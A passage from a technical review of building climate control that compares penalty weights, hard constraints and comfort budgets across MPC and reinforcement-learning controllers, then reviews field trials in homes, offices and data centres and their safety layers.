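| Soft SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.06 |
| Soft DDPG, weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.29 |
| Soft SAC, weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.80 |
| Soft DDPG, weight 100 | 2.83 | 5.17 |
| Hard MPC | 2.30 | 4.34 |
| Lagrangian SAC | 2.81 | 7.49 |
| Lagrangian DDPG | 2.76 | 12.65 |

The baseline is a weak comparison for comfort. It did not start heating before the family came home, so about half of its comfort violation fell in the two hours after a change of comfort band. Soft MPC at weight 2 used 14% less energy than the baseline and had about a ninth as much comfort violation.

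### What a larger weight costs

The weights mean more in household units. Liebeskind and colleagues measure energy relative to 0.5 kWh per square metre per day, so the penalty for one Kelvin-hour equals the penalty for w/48 kWh per square metre. In a house of 192 m² that comes to

$$\frac{w}{24/0.5}\times 192 = 4w \;\text{ kWh of electricity per Kh}$$

The optimizer will use up to 0.2 kWh to avoid one Kelvin-hour at a weight of 0.05, 8 kWh at a weight of 2, and 400 kWh at a weight of 100.

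At the lowest weights, the best policy was never to heat, as it was when energy was the only goal. Never heating produced 2,390 Kh of violation in a fortnight, an average of 7 K outside the band. MPC began to heat between weights of 0.07 and 0.11, and the learners at lower weights. MPC's 24-hour plan may explain the difference, because it assigns no value to heat the building still holds when the plan ends and so underestimates the benefit of heating.

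Between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4, energy use and comfort both changed quickly, and avoiding a Kelvin-hour of violation took only about 0.1 to 0.6 kWh for the whole house. Raising the weight from 0.375 to 2 still cut the learners' violation to about a seventh, with only 5 to 9% more energy. Going from a weight of 2 to the hard formulation took far more energy per Kelvin-hour avoided: about 13 kWh for MPC, 25 kWh for SAC and 75 kWh for DDPG.

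Hard MPC used 7% more energy than soft MPC at weight 2 and had a third less comfort violation, a trade-off many households might accept. The Lagrangian learners are harder to defend, because both used 11 to 13% more energy than the conventional baseline. Lagrangian DDPG also used 30% more energy than soft DDPG at weight 2 and reduced violation by only 11%. That reduction may be noise, because violation varied by about 6 Kh between training runs of either version.

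The extra energy in RL depends on the multiplier's ceiling of 100, which it reached in all ten runs. A lower ceiling would probably have given a smaller difference. Adjusting the weight during training had no clear advantage over fixing it at 100 from the start. Soft DDPG at that weight used 2.5% more energy than Lagrangian DDPG but had less than half the violation. Lagrangian SAC used 9% less energy than soft SAC at weight 100 but had about twice the violation.

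None of the hard controllers kept the house inside the comfort band throughout, and some violation was unavoidable in this house. The best hard controller, MPC, had 4.34 Kh of violation in a fortnight, equivalent to being 1 K too cold for about four hours and twenty minutes. Soft SAC at weight 100 had less violation than hard MPC but used 35% more energy.

Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the formulation and the weight affect energy use more than the choice of algorithm. At weight 2, the three algorithms differed by at most 2% in energy, whereas switching from the soft to the hard formulation added 7 to 33%. The conclusion applies less clearly to comfort, because at weight 2 MPC had half the violation of either learning algorithm, a bigger difference than the hard formulation made within MPC.

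MPC also had better information. It received exact forecasts of the heat from people and appliances, and it estimated the temperatures of the floor and walls, which the learners did not have. Its advantage was clearest in the two cold fortnights, when the curve joining MPC's results across the weights matched or beat 9 of SAC's 16 results and 13 of DDPG's 16 on both energy and comfort. Together, the learners' curves beat one MPC result. In the mildest fortnight, SAC's curve beat six of the eight MPC results. The cold fortnights seem the better guide for choosing between MPC and a learner, since mistakes hurt occupants most in cold weather.

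### What one reported weight tells a reader

Published RL studies of HVAC rarely include this kind of curve. Togashi reviewed 79 such studies in *Reward function design in reinforcement learning for HVAC Control* (2025) and found that researchers had chosen the weights of 68 reward structures by trial and error. Liebeskind and colleagues note that papers usually report a single value.

A reader can learn very little from a single weight. The number depends on the units, so measuring energy in kilowatt-hours instead of as a share of 0.5 kWh per square metre per day would change every weight in the Brussels experiment without changing any controller's behaviour. The effect of a given weight also depends on the algorithm. At a weight of 0.07, MPC left the house unheated and the learners did not. Even with the units and the algorithm fixed, a reader needs to know where the weight lies relative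 to the range in which comfort changes quickly, and Liebeskind and colleagues consider a single weight uninformative without this. An occupant would learn more from the resulting Kelvin-hours and the energy figure together.

A weight that works in one building may also fail in another. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, tested this in the Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Each entrant writes one controller, which is then tested on commercial buildings it has never controlled. The score combines lost comfort (weight 0.6), energy cost (0.2) and carbon emissions (0.2), and lower is better.

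Chen and colleagues compared hard and soft MPC using the same model and solver. They ran both on the challenge's 30 training scenarios and on 48 new buildings, each in a different weather setting.

| Treatment of comfort | Score, 30 training scenarios | Score, 48 new buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty weight 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty weight 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
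| Penalty weight 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| Penalty weight 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

(Scores are in thousandths, and the penalty weights are in watts per kelvin for each zone.)

Somebody tuning on the training scenarios would pick a weight of 10,000, which scored slightly better there than the hard constraint. On the new buildings, it scored 3.9% worse than the hard constraint. Its energy and carbon figures were slightly better, but its comfort loss was almost twice as large. A weight of 3,000 looked like a modest mistake in the training scenarios but sacrificed comfort in almost every new building.

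The loss, which averaged 3.9%, was also concentrated in a few buildings, with only six of the 48 more than 1% worse. Scores were 11.6% worse in Phoenix and unchanged in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the comfort limit's Lagrange multiplier, which varies with the building and the climate. A weight large enough to be safe everywhere would act as a hard constraint.

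The hard constraint won partly because the challenge gives comfort a high weight. Chen and colleagues estimated that at a comfort weight of about 0.15, the last bit of comfort would be worth exactly what was given up to get it. The challenge's weight of 0.6 is four times that. When they rescored the same runs with a comfort weight of 0.006, the penalty of 1,000, under which the controller had nearly abandoned the comfort band, scored 28% better than the hard constraint, although the buildings were just as uncomfortable as before. Which formulation looks better therefore depends on the comfort weight chosen for the benchmark.

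### Limits on what a learner may do

In the same study, Chen and colleagues trained three versions of proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm that changes its policy in small steps, each handling comfort differently. The first used a fixed penalty with the challenge's own weights, and the second used a Lagrange multiplier. The third used a projection layer that corrected each room's airflow and reheating, using a simple heat-balance model to predict which combinations would keep the room in its band.

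| Treatment | Total loss, comfort loss after 50,000 steps | After 1.2 million steps | After 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 92.3, 21.9 | 48.7, 10.1 | 47.1, 21.2 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 93.2, 21.3 | 37.8, 0.6 | 28.0, 1.6 |
| Projection layer | 61.4, 0.14 | 40.0, 0.12 | 57.2, 0.13 |

(All figures are in thousandths per step, and lower is better.)

The projection layer protected comfort from the first check onwards. At that check, the other two versions had about 150 times the comfort loss of the projected version. Early protection matters for any controller that will keep learning in an occupied building. With longer training, the projected version's energy and carbon results got worse in both runs. Chen and colleagues have not found the cause, but they suspect that the algorithm credits the action the policy proposed instead of the corrected action the building received.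 The Lagrangian version ended with the lowest total loss, but with roughly twelve times the comfort loss of the projected version.

The fixed penalty's failure is the most surprising. The penalty's weight was about four times what the theory of exact penalties requires, enough to guarantee that the best possible policy would keep the rooms in their bands, but training never found that policy. Chen and colleagues conjecture that one reward for the whole building gives the learner too little information about which room was cold.

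These results also suggest that the claim that the algorithm matters little applies less widely. On the challenge's hidden test buildings, hard MPC scored 0.012. The PPO versions, trained for 1.2 million steps, scored 0.035 with the multiplier, 0.050 with projection and 0.059 with the fixed penalty. Liebeskind and colleagues had tuned each learner for one house, whereas Chen and colleagues trained one policy for many buildings with mostly standard settings. Learners seem to match MPC only after much tuning for the particular building.

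Another way to restrain a learner is to build the limit into its penalty function. A log barrier adds a penalty of −log(m), where m is the distance to the edge of the band. The penalty is 0 at a margin of 1 K, 2.3 at 0.1 K and 4.6 at 0.01 K, and it rises without limit as the room approaches the edge. Zhang, Frison and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to house heating in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Heat Pump Control*. Their 2026 version uses a smoothed barrier with SAC because, they reason, the best operation usually lies close to the edge of what the limits allow. In two simulated scenarios, they found that it matched or beat MPC while keeping to the comfort constraints. Unlike Liebeskind and colleagues, they also tested it with noisy sensors and with a mismatch between the model and the building.

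### Guarantees that cover something other than comfort

In papers on RL for buildings, "safe" does not always mean safe for the occupants. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (Jüni, Montazeri et al., 2026) presents a filter that guarantees compliance with requests from the electricity grid operator, such as using 30% less heating energy than usual between 18:00 and 04:00. At each step the filter divides the energy still allowed by the time remaining, adds a tolerance, and caps the heating power at the result. If 0.6 kWh remains for three hours, the average is 200 W, and a tolerance of 20% gives a cap of 240 W. The tolerance shrinks towards the end of the period so that total energy use meets the request.

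This guarantee needs no model of the building because the controller sets the energy use directly. Room temperature has no such protection. Jüni and colleagues simulated a bedroom in a Swiss apartment for a month:

| Controller | Violation (Kh) | Energy (kWh) | Cost (Swiss francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 97.12 | 134.62 | 40.75 |
| RL, no grid requests | 75.62 | 67.95 | 21.41 |
| RL with grid requests | 100.56 | 63.68 | 18.07 |
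| RL with grid requests and filter | 103.56 | 69.02 | 19.42 |

Without the filter, the learner missed some grid requests even though its reward penalized missing them. With the filter, it met them all, and the bedroom was outside its comfort band slightly more than under the rule-based controller. Most of that increase came from meeting grid requests, and the filter added only 3 Kh.

A shorter, three-day test had suggested the opposite, with 45.5% less violation under the filtered controller than under the rule-based one. Jüni and colleagues suggest that grid requests may be inappropriate in extreme weather. The room's large windows also kept it unusually warm, so they had to set the band at 23.5 to 25 °C for the controller to need to act at all.

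Ceusters and colleagues (2023) proposed an adaptive safety layer, also based on projection, for buildings with several energy sources. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* (2024) applied their layer to a home battery and an electric car. The energy manager chose new targets every 15 minutes, and the layer checked them against the latest measurements every 5 seconds. The layer enforced the balance between electricity supply and demand and the limit of the grid connection. The test did not cover minimum run times or limits on how fast equipment may change its output, both of which would protect the machinery.

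Hedayat, Ziarati and Manganelli (2025), in *A Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning Framework for HVAC Optimization*, built equipment limits into the learner. Their policy for a five-zone office cannot output a supply-air temperature outside 12 to 20 °C or change it by more than 1 °C in five minutes. If the air is at 14 °C and the network computes 18 °C, the command becomes 15 °C. Comfort is part of the reward and of a further training penalty, so it remains a soft constraint.

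In the like-for-like comparison, the built-in limits reduced violations from 2.6 to 0.4 a day relative to ordinary DDPG. Degree-weighted time outside the comfort band fell from 4.8 to 3.1 Kh. MPC with perfect forecasts had no violations but still left 3.9 Kh of discomfort, which is measured separately. The abstract gives energy savings of 34.7% relative to a rule-based controller, but the like-for-like figures (88.9 kWh against 100.9) imply about 12%.

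### What the simulators leave out

Exact forecasts help MPC in particular, and Liebeskind and colleagues acknowledge that forecast errors may affect hard and soft formulations differently. Hedayat and colleagues gave MPC forecasts with typical errors of 1 °C in outdoor temperature, 15% in sunshine and up to 10% in the heat from people and equipment. Energy use rose by about 4%, from 93.4 to 96.8 kWh, but discomfort rose by a third, from 3.9 to 5.2 Kh, so measuring energy use alone would have missed most of the damage.

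MPC had another advantage in the Brussels experiment because Liebeskind and colleagues fitted its model to data from the same simulator they then used to test it. The model predicted the indoor temperature to within about 0.25 K on fresh data. A real house is harder to predict because it changes when somebody leaves a door open or moves a sofa in front of a radiator.

The experiment also covers only one house, in one climate, with no cooling. The simulator treats the house as a single zone, so it cannot represent a warm living room and a cold bedroom. Chen and colleagues tested many more buildings, each with many rooms, but all of them came from one simulator.

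The Brussels results also leave out compressor wear. Liebeskind and colleagues compare controllers on energy and temperature violation, so a policy that switched the compressor on and off all day would look as good as one that ran it gently if both figures were the same. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* shows how much such an omission can matter. Its wear penalty led SAC to learn a different kind of control, in which it varied the compressor's speed as an inverter-driven heat pump does.

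These simulations also leave out how people react to the cold. The Brussels family's heat output comes from a fixed year of data, so nobody in the house plugs in a fan heater on a cold evening.

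## Field trials in occupied homes and offices

In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran MPC and RL for about a month each in the same occupied house in West Lafayette, Indiana. The 208 m² house dates from the 1920s. A heat pump warms its air, with less efficient electric resistance heaters as backup. The occupants could fill in a short survey whenever they felt uncomfortable. In all the earlier peer-reviewed work the team knew of, RL had run in homes for a total of 43 days.

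Every hour, each controller planned the next 24 hours and sent the thermostat a new setpoint. The occupants had asked for 18 °C from midnight to 6 am and 20 °C for the rest of the day. Comfort was a soft constraint, with a penalty for every degree of deviation from those temperatures.

Every 12 hours, MPC reset its discomfort penalty by finding the lowest value at which the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD) would average under 10%, then multiplying it by 1.1 for the day or 0.2 for the night. The learner's reward had a fixed discomfort penalty of $3 per Kelvin-hour. With electricity at $0.15 per kWh, this equals 20 kWh per Kelvin-hour, two and a half times the penalty at a weight of 2 in the Brussels house. The learner planned with internal weights rather than this penalty. It first learned those weights by imitating a month of the house's ordinary operation, without a simulator. The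 $3 penalty affected only later corrections to the weights, which the learner normally made at midnight.

| | Ordinary thermostat | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable days | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Mean indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Mean PPD | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Highest PPD | 21.8% | 24.7% | 29.2% |
| Energy saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9%) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.4%) |
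| Energy saving, adjusted for indoor–outdoor difference | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2%) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9%) |

(The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.)

The occupants' schedule of preferred temperatures averages 19.5 °C over a day. On average, the ordinary thermostat kept the house 0.4 °C warmer than that, MPC 0.4 °C cooler and RL 1.2 °C cooler. RL's shortfall adds up to at least 29 kelvin-hours a day below the preferred temperature.

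The two rows of savings differ because a cooler house loses less heat. The upper row includes savings from letting the house cool down. The lower row compares electricity use at the same indoor-outdoor temperature difference, so it includes only the savings from running the equipment better. RL's saving is about 60% smaller in the lower row, and MPC's is a little under 40% smaller. These percentages are rough because the rows come from separate regressions, but well over half of RL's saving seems to have come from cooler rooms. Neither row shows a statistically significant difference between MPC and RL.

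Mulayim and colleagues calculated the predicted percentage of dissatisfied occupants (PPD) assuming the same clothing and activity throughout, so it depends only on indoor temperature and adds little independent evidence about comfort. PPD under reinforcement learning (RL) was still above the 10% that practitioners usually accept. The comparison also spans different winters. Model predictive control (MPC) alternated with the ordinary thermostat in early 2023, and RL ran in January and February 2025.

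### Three reports of discomfort

The occupants reported discomfort three times while RL was running, first on the second day, after the house had turned cold. Mulayim and colleagues had chosen imitation as a "safe but suboptimal" way to begin, but it left the learner with a weight of almost zero on temperature. That weight rose to about one during the first day, when the learner updated every two hours, and kept rising slowly for the rest of the month. The learner corrected itself in the right direction, but only after the occupants had been cold.

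The other two reports, on 13 and 15 February, are harder to deal with. It was −11 °C outside on one occasion and 0 °C on the other. Both times the setpoint and the measured indoor temperature were 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had asked for at that hour, so the controller's measurements showed no problem.

These two reports show a limit that was met but badly chosen. Somebody may have been awake when the schedule assumed that everyone was in bed. After three weeks of lower temperatures, the walls and windows may have been colder than usual, which makes a room feel colder at the same air temperature. One bedroom may have been colder than the rest of the house. The published data don't show which explanation is right. A heavier comfort penalty would not have helped, because it would only have kept the house closer to 18 °C.

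A fixed rule also blocked any setpoint below 17 °C, whichever controller proposed it. Mulayim and colleagues write that this rule kept the house from reaching unsafe temperatures. But the rule is an action constraint, so it guarantees only the setpoint, and the actual temperature still depends on the heat pump. The rule had no effect on the two later reports, because 18 °C is above the limit.

### Two thermometers in one house

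Both controllers measured the house's temperature with a sensor in the return duct, which carries air back to the heat pump. That sensor had a finer resolution than the thermostat's and measured mixed air from the whole house. The thermostat, which controlled when the heat pump ran, used its own sensor elsewhere.

Suppose the duct sensor reads 18.5 °C and the thermostat reads 19.2 °C. The learner plans to warm the house to 19 °C within the hour, so it sends that as the setpoint. The thermostat already reads above 19 °C, so it leaves the heat pump off, and an hour later the duct sensor reads 18.3 °C. At its next update, the learner compares the planned and measured temperatures and treats the gap as an error in its model of the house. It may raise its estimate of how much heat the walls leak, when the actual cause is that the heating never ran.

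In the trial, the thermostat often stopped the heating early in this way, so the house used less energy than the learner had planned and the learner trained on misleading data. By the end of the month, its model implied that sunshine cools the house. Mulayim and colleagues suggest this mismatch as one cause, and suspect that the temperature also varied too little for the learner to work out the properties of the house. MPC had the same two sensors, but its model was fixed, so misleading data from one hour could not make the model less accurate in later hours.

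Communication and measurement failures interrupted the RL run five times, for about seven days in all. If the network drops a setpoint but the learner records it as carried out, the learner will wrongly attribute the next temperature reading to that setpoint. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using that hour's data for learning.

### Limiting how often the band is broken

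When an optimizer puts a price on discomfort, such as $3 per Kelvin-hour, a household cannot tell how many cold hours to expect. Shi, Salzmann and Jones (2024) instead let the user set the share of time that a building may spend outside its comfort band. *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control* reports their test of the method in the Polydome, an occupied 600 m², 200-seat lecture hall on a campus in Lausanne.

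Their controller keeps a running number a, which it updates every quarter of an hour:

$$a \leftarrow a + \eta\,(\alpha - v)$$

Here α is the permitted share of violations, η is a step size, and v is 1 if the hall is outside the band and 0 otherwise. With α = 5% and η = 0.1, each quarter-hour inside the band adds 0.005 to a and each quarter-hour outside subtracts 0.095, so it takes 19 quarter-hours inside to offset one outside. As a falls, the controller keeps the predicted temperature further from the edge of the band, by a margin based on its past prediction errors. If a reaches zero, the hall's conventional controller takes over until a is positive again.

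Shi and colleagues prove that the share of violations will not exceed α in the long run. They assume nothing about how forecast errors are distributed, but they do assume that the conventional controller, if left in charge for long enough, would keep violations within the target. The share can still exceed the target in a single week. When they started one week-long run with a high value of a, the share stayed above 5% for most of the week before it came down.

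The energy comparison used summer days with similar weather and a constant temperature band of 21 to 25 °C. With a 5% target, the hall was outside the band 5.0% of the time over six days and used 20.5% less energy than under the conventional controller. With a 10% target, it was outside the band 8.3% of the time over five days and used 24.3% less energy. The conventional controller kept the hall within the band throughout its four days.

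A violation rate doesn't account for how far the temperature goes outside its limits, so only a separate penalty in the objective discourages the controller from letting the hall drift far above 25 °C. In simulations with the same 5% target, violations came to 0.03 kelvin-hours (Kh) in a house, 0.65 Kh in an office and 0.88 Kh in a school. A user who chose 5% for all three buildings would have unknowingly accepted very different amounts of discomfort.

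### A budget in Kelvin-hours

Shi and Jones replaced the count of violations with an account in Kelvin-hours. It works as follows.

1. The user sets an allowance α, in Kelvin-hours per quarter-hour step. An allowance of 0.02 corresponds to an average of 0.08 K outside the band.
2. After each step, the controller measures the actual violation v and adds α − v to the account.
3. It turns the balance into a shift of the band. A surplus loosens both edges, which saves energy, and an overspend tightens them.
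4. It plans the next hours with MPC as usual, using the shifted band, and then returns to step 2.

With the settings they used, each Kelvin-hour of surplus moves the edges by 1 K. If B is the balance, the shift is

$$\delta = \text{clip}\big(B - \varepsilon,\; -\varepsilon,\; \delta_{max}\big), \qquad B = \sum_j (\alpha - v_j)$$

The safety margin ε covers prediction errors, and δ_max caps the loosening at 1 K in the simulations and 0.5 K in the field.

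Suppose the lower limit is 21 °C, the margin is 0.3 K and the allowance is 0.02. The account starts empty, so the controller first aims for at least 21.3 °C. Each quarter-hour without a violation lowers that edge by 0.02 K, and after 15 of them it is back at 21 °C. If the edge keeps falling and the room temperature follows it, violations begin to use up the allowance. At 20.92 °C, the violation uses exactly 0.02 Kh per quarter-hour, and the edge stops moving. A single quarter-hour at 20 °C would use 0.25 Kh and raise the edge by 0.23 K.

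In steady conditions, then, the feedback spreads the allowance thinly, but an average alone does not require this. Take their smallest simulated allowance, 0.005 Kh per step, which averages 0.02 K. Over the 96 steps of a day it comes to

$$96 \times 0.005 = 0.48\ \text{Kh}$$

The controller could stay inside the band for 23 hours and spend the last hour 0.48 K below it, which few people would notice. By the same arithmetic, the largest allowance tried in a home, 0.05 Kh per step, would permit an hour at 4.8 K below the band. The average limits only the total amount of cold, but the controller cannot plan a dip this deep because the cap on loosening lets the edge of the band move by only 0.5 K.

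The rule also lets the controller save up allowance while nobody is home. The Brussels family is out for 13 hours on a weekday, when the lower limit is only 16 °C and violations are rare. At 0.02 Kh per step, the controller saves 1.04 Kh in that time. The family could therefore come back to a house almost 1 K below its evening limit.

In the simulated Brussels house, the controller generally ended close to its violation allowance with all four prediction models. Sensor noise and forecast errors differed in each run. With an allowance of 0.005, the controller used 31.9% less energy than the default controller and had 36.2% less violation. Raising the allowance tenfold increased the energy saving only to 35.7% but raised violation to nearly seven times the default controller's. In a simulated two-room flat in Milan, where each room had its own allowance, energy use fell by 18.9 to 20.5% and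 violation fell by 9.4 to 64.3%, depending on the room and its allowance.

Shi and Jones ran the field test in an occupied house in Switzerland with a heat pump and underfloor heating. They controlled one living floor and treated it as occupied at all hours, so the account could not build up a surplus while the floor was empty. They tested three budgets for six days each in 2026.

| Controller and dates | Allowance (Kh) | Violation (Kh) | Heat delivered (kWh per day) | Mean outdoor temperature |
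|---|---|---|---|---|
| House's usual controller, 20–26 February | – | 1.2 | 97.1 | 8.1 °C |
| Budget 0.015, 22–28 March | 8.6 | 8.4 | 83.9 | 6.3 °C |
| Budget 0.030, 11–17 May | 17.3 | 16.0 | 62.6 | 9.7 °C |
| Budget 0.050, 13–19 April | 28.8 | 16.4 | 27.3 | 12.6 °C |

(Allowances and violations are totals for six days, calculated from the averages per step.)

The two smaller budgets worked as intended, with violations slightly below the allowance. An open window caused a short dip in the May run, but the budget covered it. The April run is a weak test of the largest budget because mild weather kept the house warm with almost no heating for the last three days. It ended with about 12 Kh unused. Under the update rule, unused budget does not expire, so if the following week had turned cold, the house could have spent roughly the first day and a half at 0.5 K below the limit before the band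 started to tighten.

The heating figures do not show how much energy was saved, because the weather differed between runs. The run with the least heating had the warmest weather, and the sun was about twice as strong in the two spring runs with larger budgets as in the February run. Shi and Jones therefore do not compare the runs' energy use.

Ordinary soft-constrained MPC also ran for two days at each of three penalty weights. As the weight fell from 50 to 1, the average violation rose from 0.0057 to 0.0537 Kh per step. A resident who wanted an average of 0.015 Kh per step would have had to find the right weight by trial and error.

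The residents also helped set the limit. The lower limit was 21.5 °C in dull weather, 20.5 °C in moderate sun and 19.5 °C in strong sun, because they had said they were comfortable with less heating when the sun was out. Their feedback also determined how much floor temperature counted in the comfort measurement. This kind of adjustment addresses the problem behind the two later complaints in Indiana. No budget could have solved that problem, because the violation at 18 °C was zero.

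### Learners in offices

Trials of reinforcement learning in offices had similar difficulties. In *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025) used a 60 m² test office in Berkeley, California, with heated mannequins and injected carbon dioxide to simulate the body heat and breath of six workers. During working hours, the controller had only four options, which combined an outdoor-air damper opening of 20% or 100% with a chilled-water temperature of 6.7 or 10 °C.

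On seven mild days, the learner opened the damper wide and cooled the room with outdoor air. Guo and colleagues estimate that the learner would use 16.8% less energy than the rule-based controller in such weather. The extra outdoor air also lowered the carbon dioxide level, which the reward did not include.

This strategy did not work on hot days. On one of them, the learner kept the requested water temperature at 10 °C while the room warmed past its 22 °C setpoint. After an hour, a separate safety rule lowered the water temperature. The discomfort penalty was large enough, since one degree outside the permitted range counted ten times as much as the most energy the system normally used in a step. Guo and colleagues suspect that the training included too little hot weather, that the simulator represented this situation poorly, or that training had not fully converged. They cannot tell which,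 because the policy is a neural network whose choices they cannot inspect.

*Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller* (Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in a 23 m² office near Zurich in July and August 2023. The controller operated a valve that sent cool water through the ceiling, and was meant to keep the room between 22 and 24 °C. The researchers compared it with six days of rule-based control in late June.

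Compared with the rule-based controller, the first version of the learner had 69% less temperature violation and used 9% less cooling. The building's operators then lowered the water temperature, which gave the ceiling more cooling power. A retrained version had 68% less violation than the rule-based controller but used more cooling. The room temperature still rose about half a degree above the band late in the day during a hot spell in August, with the valve almost fully open. Silvestri and colleagues attribute the rise to the extreme heat and sun and the ceiling's limited cooling capacity. The learner had also been holding the room at around 24 °C, which left little margin.

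Silvestri and colleagues corrected these violation figures for the weather, scaling down both cooling and violations on hot, sunny days because such days are harder for any controller. Only 69% of the violation counts on a day that is 20% hotter (in degrees Celsius) and 20% sunnier than average. The correction makes the comparison between controllers fairer, but it understates what people in the office felt on the hottest days. They also left out days with more than two and a half hours of lost connection. During those gaps, the office's default controller took over, so a network fault did not leave the room without cooling.

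The longest of these office trials lasted a year, from April 2023 to March 2024. In *Experimental insights on CIRLEM*, Hosseini, Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a learning controller in eight rooms on a campus in Grenoble, including offices, a laboratory and a classroom. The rooms used 18% less energy than a neural network trained on earlier records predicted they would have used without the controller. Heating fell by 5% and cooling by 32%. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the controller maintained thermal comfort.

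The reward design put comfort at risk. It normally gave comfort and energy equal weight, but comfort's share dropped to 15% when energy use rose above the 90th percentile of past use for the season. Energy use tends to be highest in extreme weather, so comfort had the least weight when the rooms were hardest to keep comfortable.

Occupants could also change the settings on a screen in each room, but Hosseini and colleagues had the controller replace those choices every 15 minutes to prevent wasted energy. An occupant who turns up the heating gives direct evidence that the setting is wrong for them, and the next update undid that correction. Occupants also had an online survey, but a survey helps them only after someone reads it and acts on it.

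### Rare and slow harms in short trials

Even for energy, which a meter records every day, 23 days gave Mulayim and colleagues an interval from 4.4 to 30.9% for MPC's saving. Harms that occur on only a few days are much harder to measure. If a harm has the same chance p of occurring each day, independently of other days, a trial of n days misses it entirely with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

| Chance of the harm on any one day | Missed in 6 days | Missed in 23 days | Missed in a year |
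|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 9% | almost never |
| 1 in 100 | 94% | 79% | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 98% | 69% |

A trial that records no harm in 23 days cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that the harm happens on one day in eight. The evidence is weaker still because days are not independent. A trial in a mild February includes no severe frost, however many days it lasts. Guo and colleagues ran their learner on nine days, only two of which were hot. If the weather had stayed mild, they would have reported a 16.8% saving and seen no sign that the learner could overheat the room.

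A longer trial in the same house still leaves out other houses, and it cannot show what happens to a newborn baby or an elderly person too ill to fill in a survey if nobody like that lives there. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that one year cannot include every rare extreme, but they argue that their results should carry over because they designed the method to cope with extremes. This argument rests on the design, and the year of data adds little support.

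Short trials are good at exposing faults that are present every day. In Indiana, the disagreement between the two thermometers affected the learner throughout the month, and the learner's low initial weight on temperature led to a complaint within two days. Neither fault depended on rare weather, and a simulator with one perfect temperature sensor would not have revealed the thermometer disagreement. Mulayim and colleagues learned of the discomfort at 18 °C because they had given the occupants a way to report it, whereas temperature logs alone would have made those two nights look successful.

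Slow harms need a different kind of measurement. A compressor that will wear out in six years instead of fifteen still works perfectly after a month, but its daily starts can be counted within the first week. A short trial can therefore give early warning if somebody knows which quantity leads to the harm and records it. Mulayim and colleagues did not penalize their learner for frequent switching, but they mention such a penalty as a possible addition to protect the equipment.

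## The DeepMind and Trane trials on commercial chiller plants

Google used machine learning to cool its own data centres before DeepMind, its AI laboratory, tried the method in other people's buildings. A data centre is an easier place to start because its cooling load is fairly steady and its temperature limits mainly protect servers rather than people.

### From advice to direct control at Google

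*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system that only made recommendations. Its neural networks learned from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computers use. Minimizing that ratio alone could let the servers overheat, so two more sets of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that each recommendation would keep the data center within operating limits.

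Google reported a 40% cut in cooling energy and published a graph of one typical test day, during which the recommendations were switched on and then off. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics later faulted the 40% figure for not being peer reviewed or reproducible.

Operators found the software's advice laborious to carry out, so in 2017 Google started letting the software control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) lists eight safeguards. Before a command is carried out, the software drops any action it has low confidence in, and the cloud software and the local control system each check the chosen command against their own list of limits. The cloud software stays in constant communication with the plant, and a monitor checks for broken limits. If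 the software breaks one, control passes automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. Conventional rules serve as the backup, and a human operator can override the software at any time.

Google also kept the software within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen it later. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30%. That figure compares the plant with its own past performance, so it may include the effects of other changes made during those months.

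Researchers disagree about whether this system counts as reinforcement learning (RL). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as RL without a public primary source showing that it is. Luo and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, describe their own RL algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. The label matters little for side effects, because in both systems networks predict the results of many possible commands, and a search then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use among those predicted to stay within the limits.

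### Data-centre cooling since 2018

Meta has used a learned controller since 2021 to set the airflow in some of its data centres. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports 20% less fan energy and 4% less water in one pilot region. Engineers trained the policy in a simulator because a policy that learned on the live plant might overheat the servers. The controller chose only the airflow, while the permitted ranges of air temperature (18 to 30 °C) and humidity (13 to 80%) stayed fixed. Meta writes that temperatures never left the specification.

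*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu et al., 2025) describes a policy trained without a simulator, on 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China. The policy then set the fans and water valves of the rooms' air-cooling units. The operator at first let it control only four units per room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. The paper reports energy savings of 14 to 21% over 2,000 hours of operation, with no violation of the limits, which included 25 °C for the air entering the servers.

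Those savings cover only the air-cooling units. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the cold-water valves wider, which could have shifted work to the chillers elsewhere in the building. Zhan and colleagues checked for this and found that the water temperature and water pump speed barely changed when the policy took over. They did not report the chillers' energy use.

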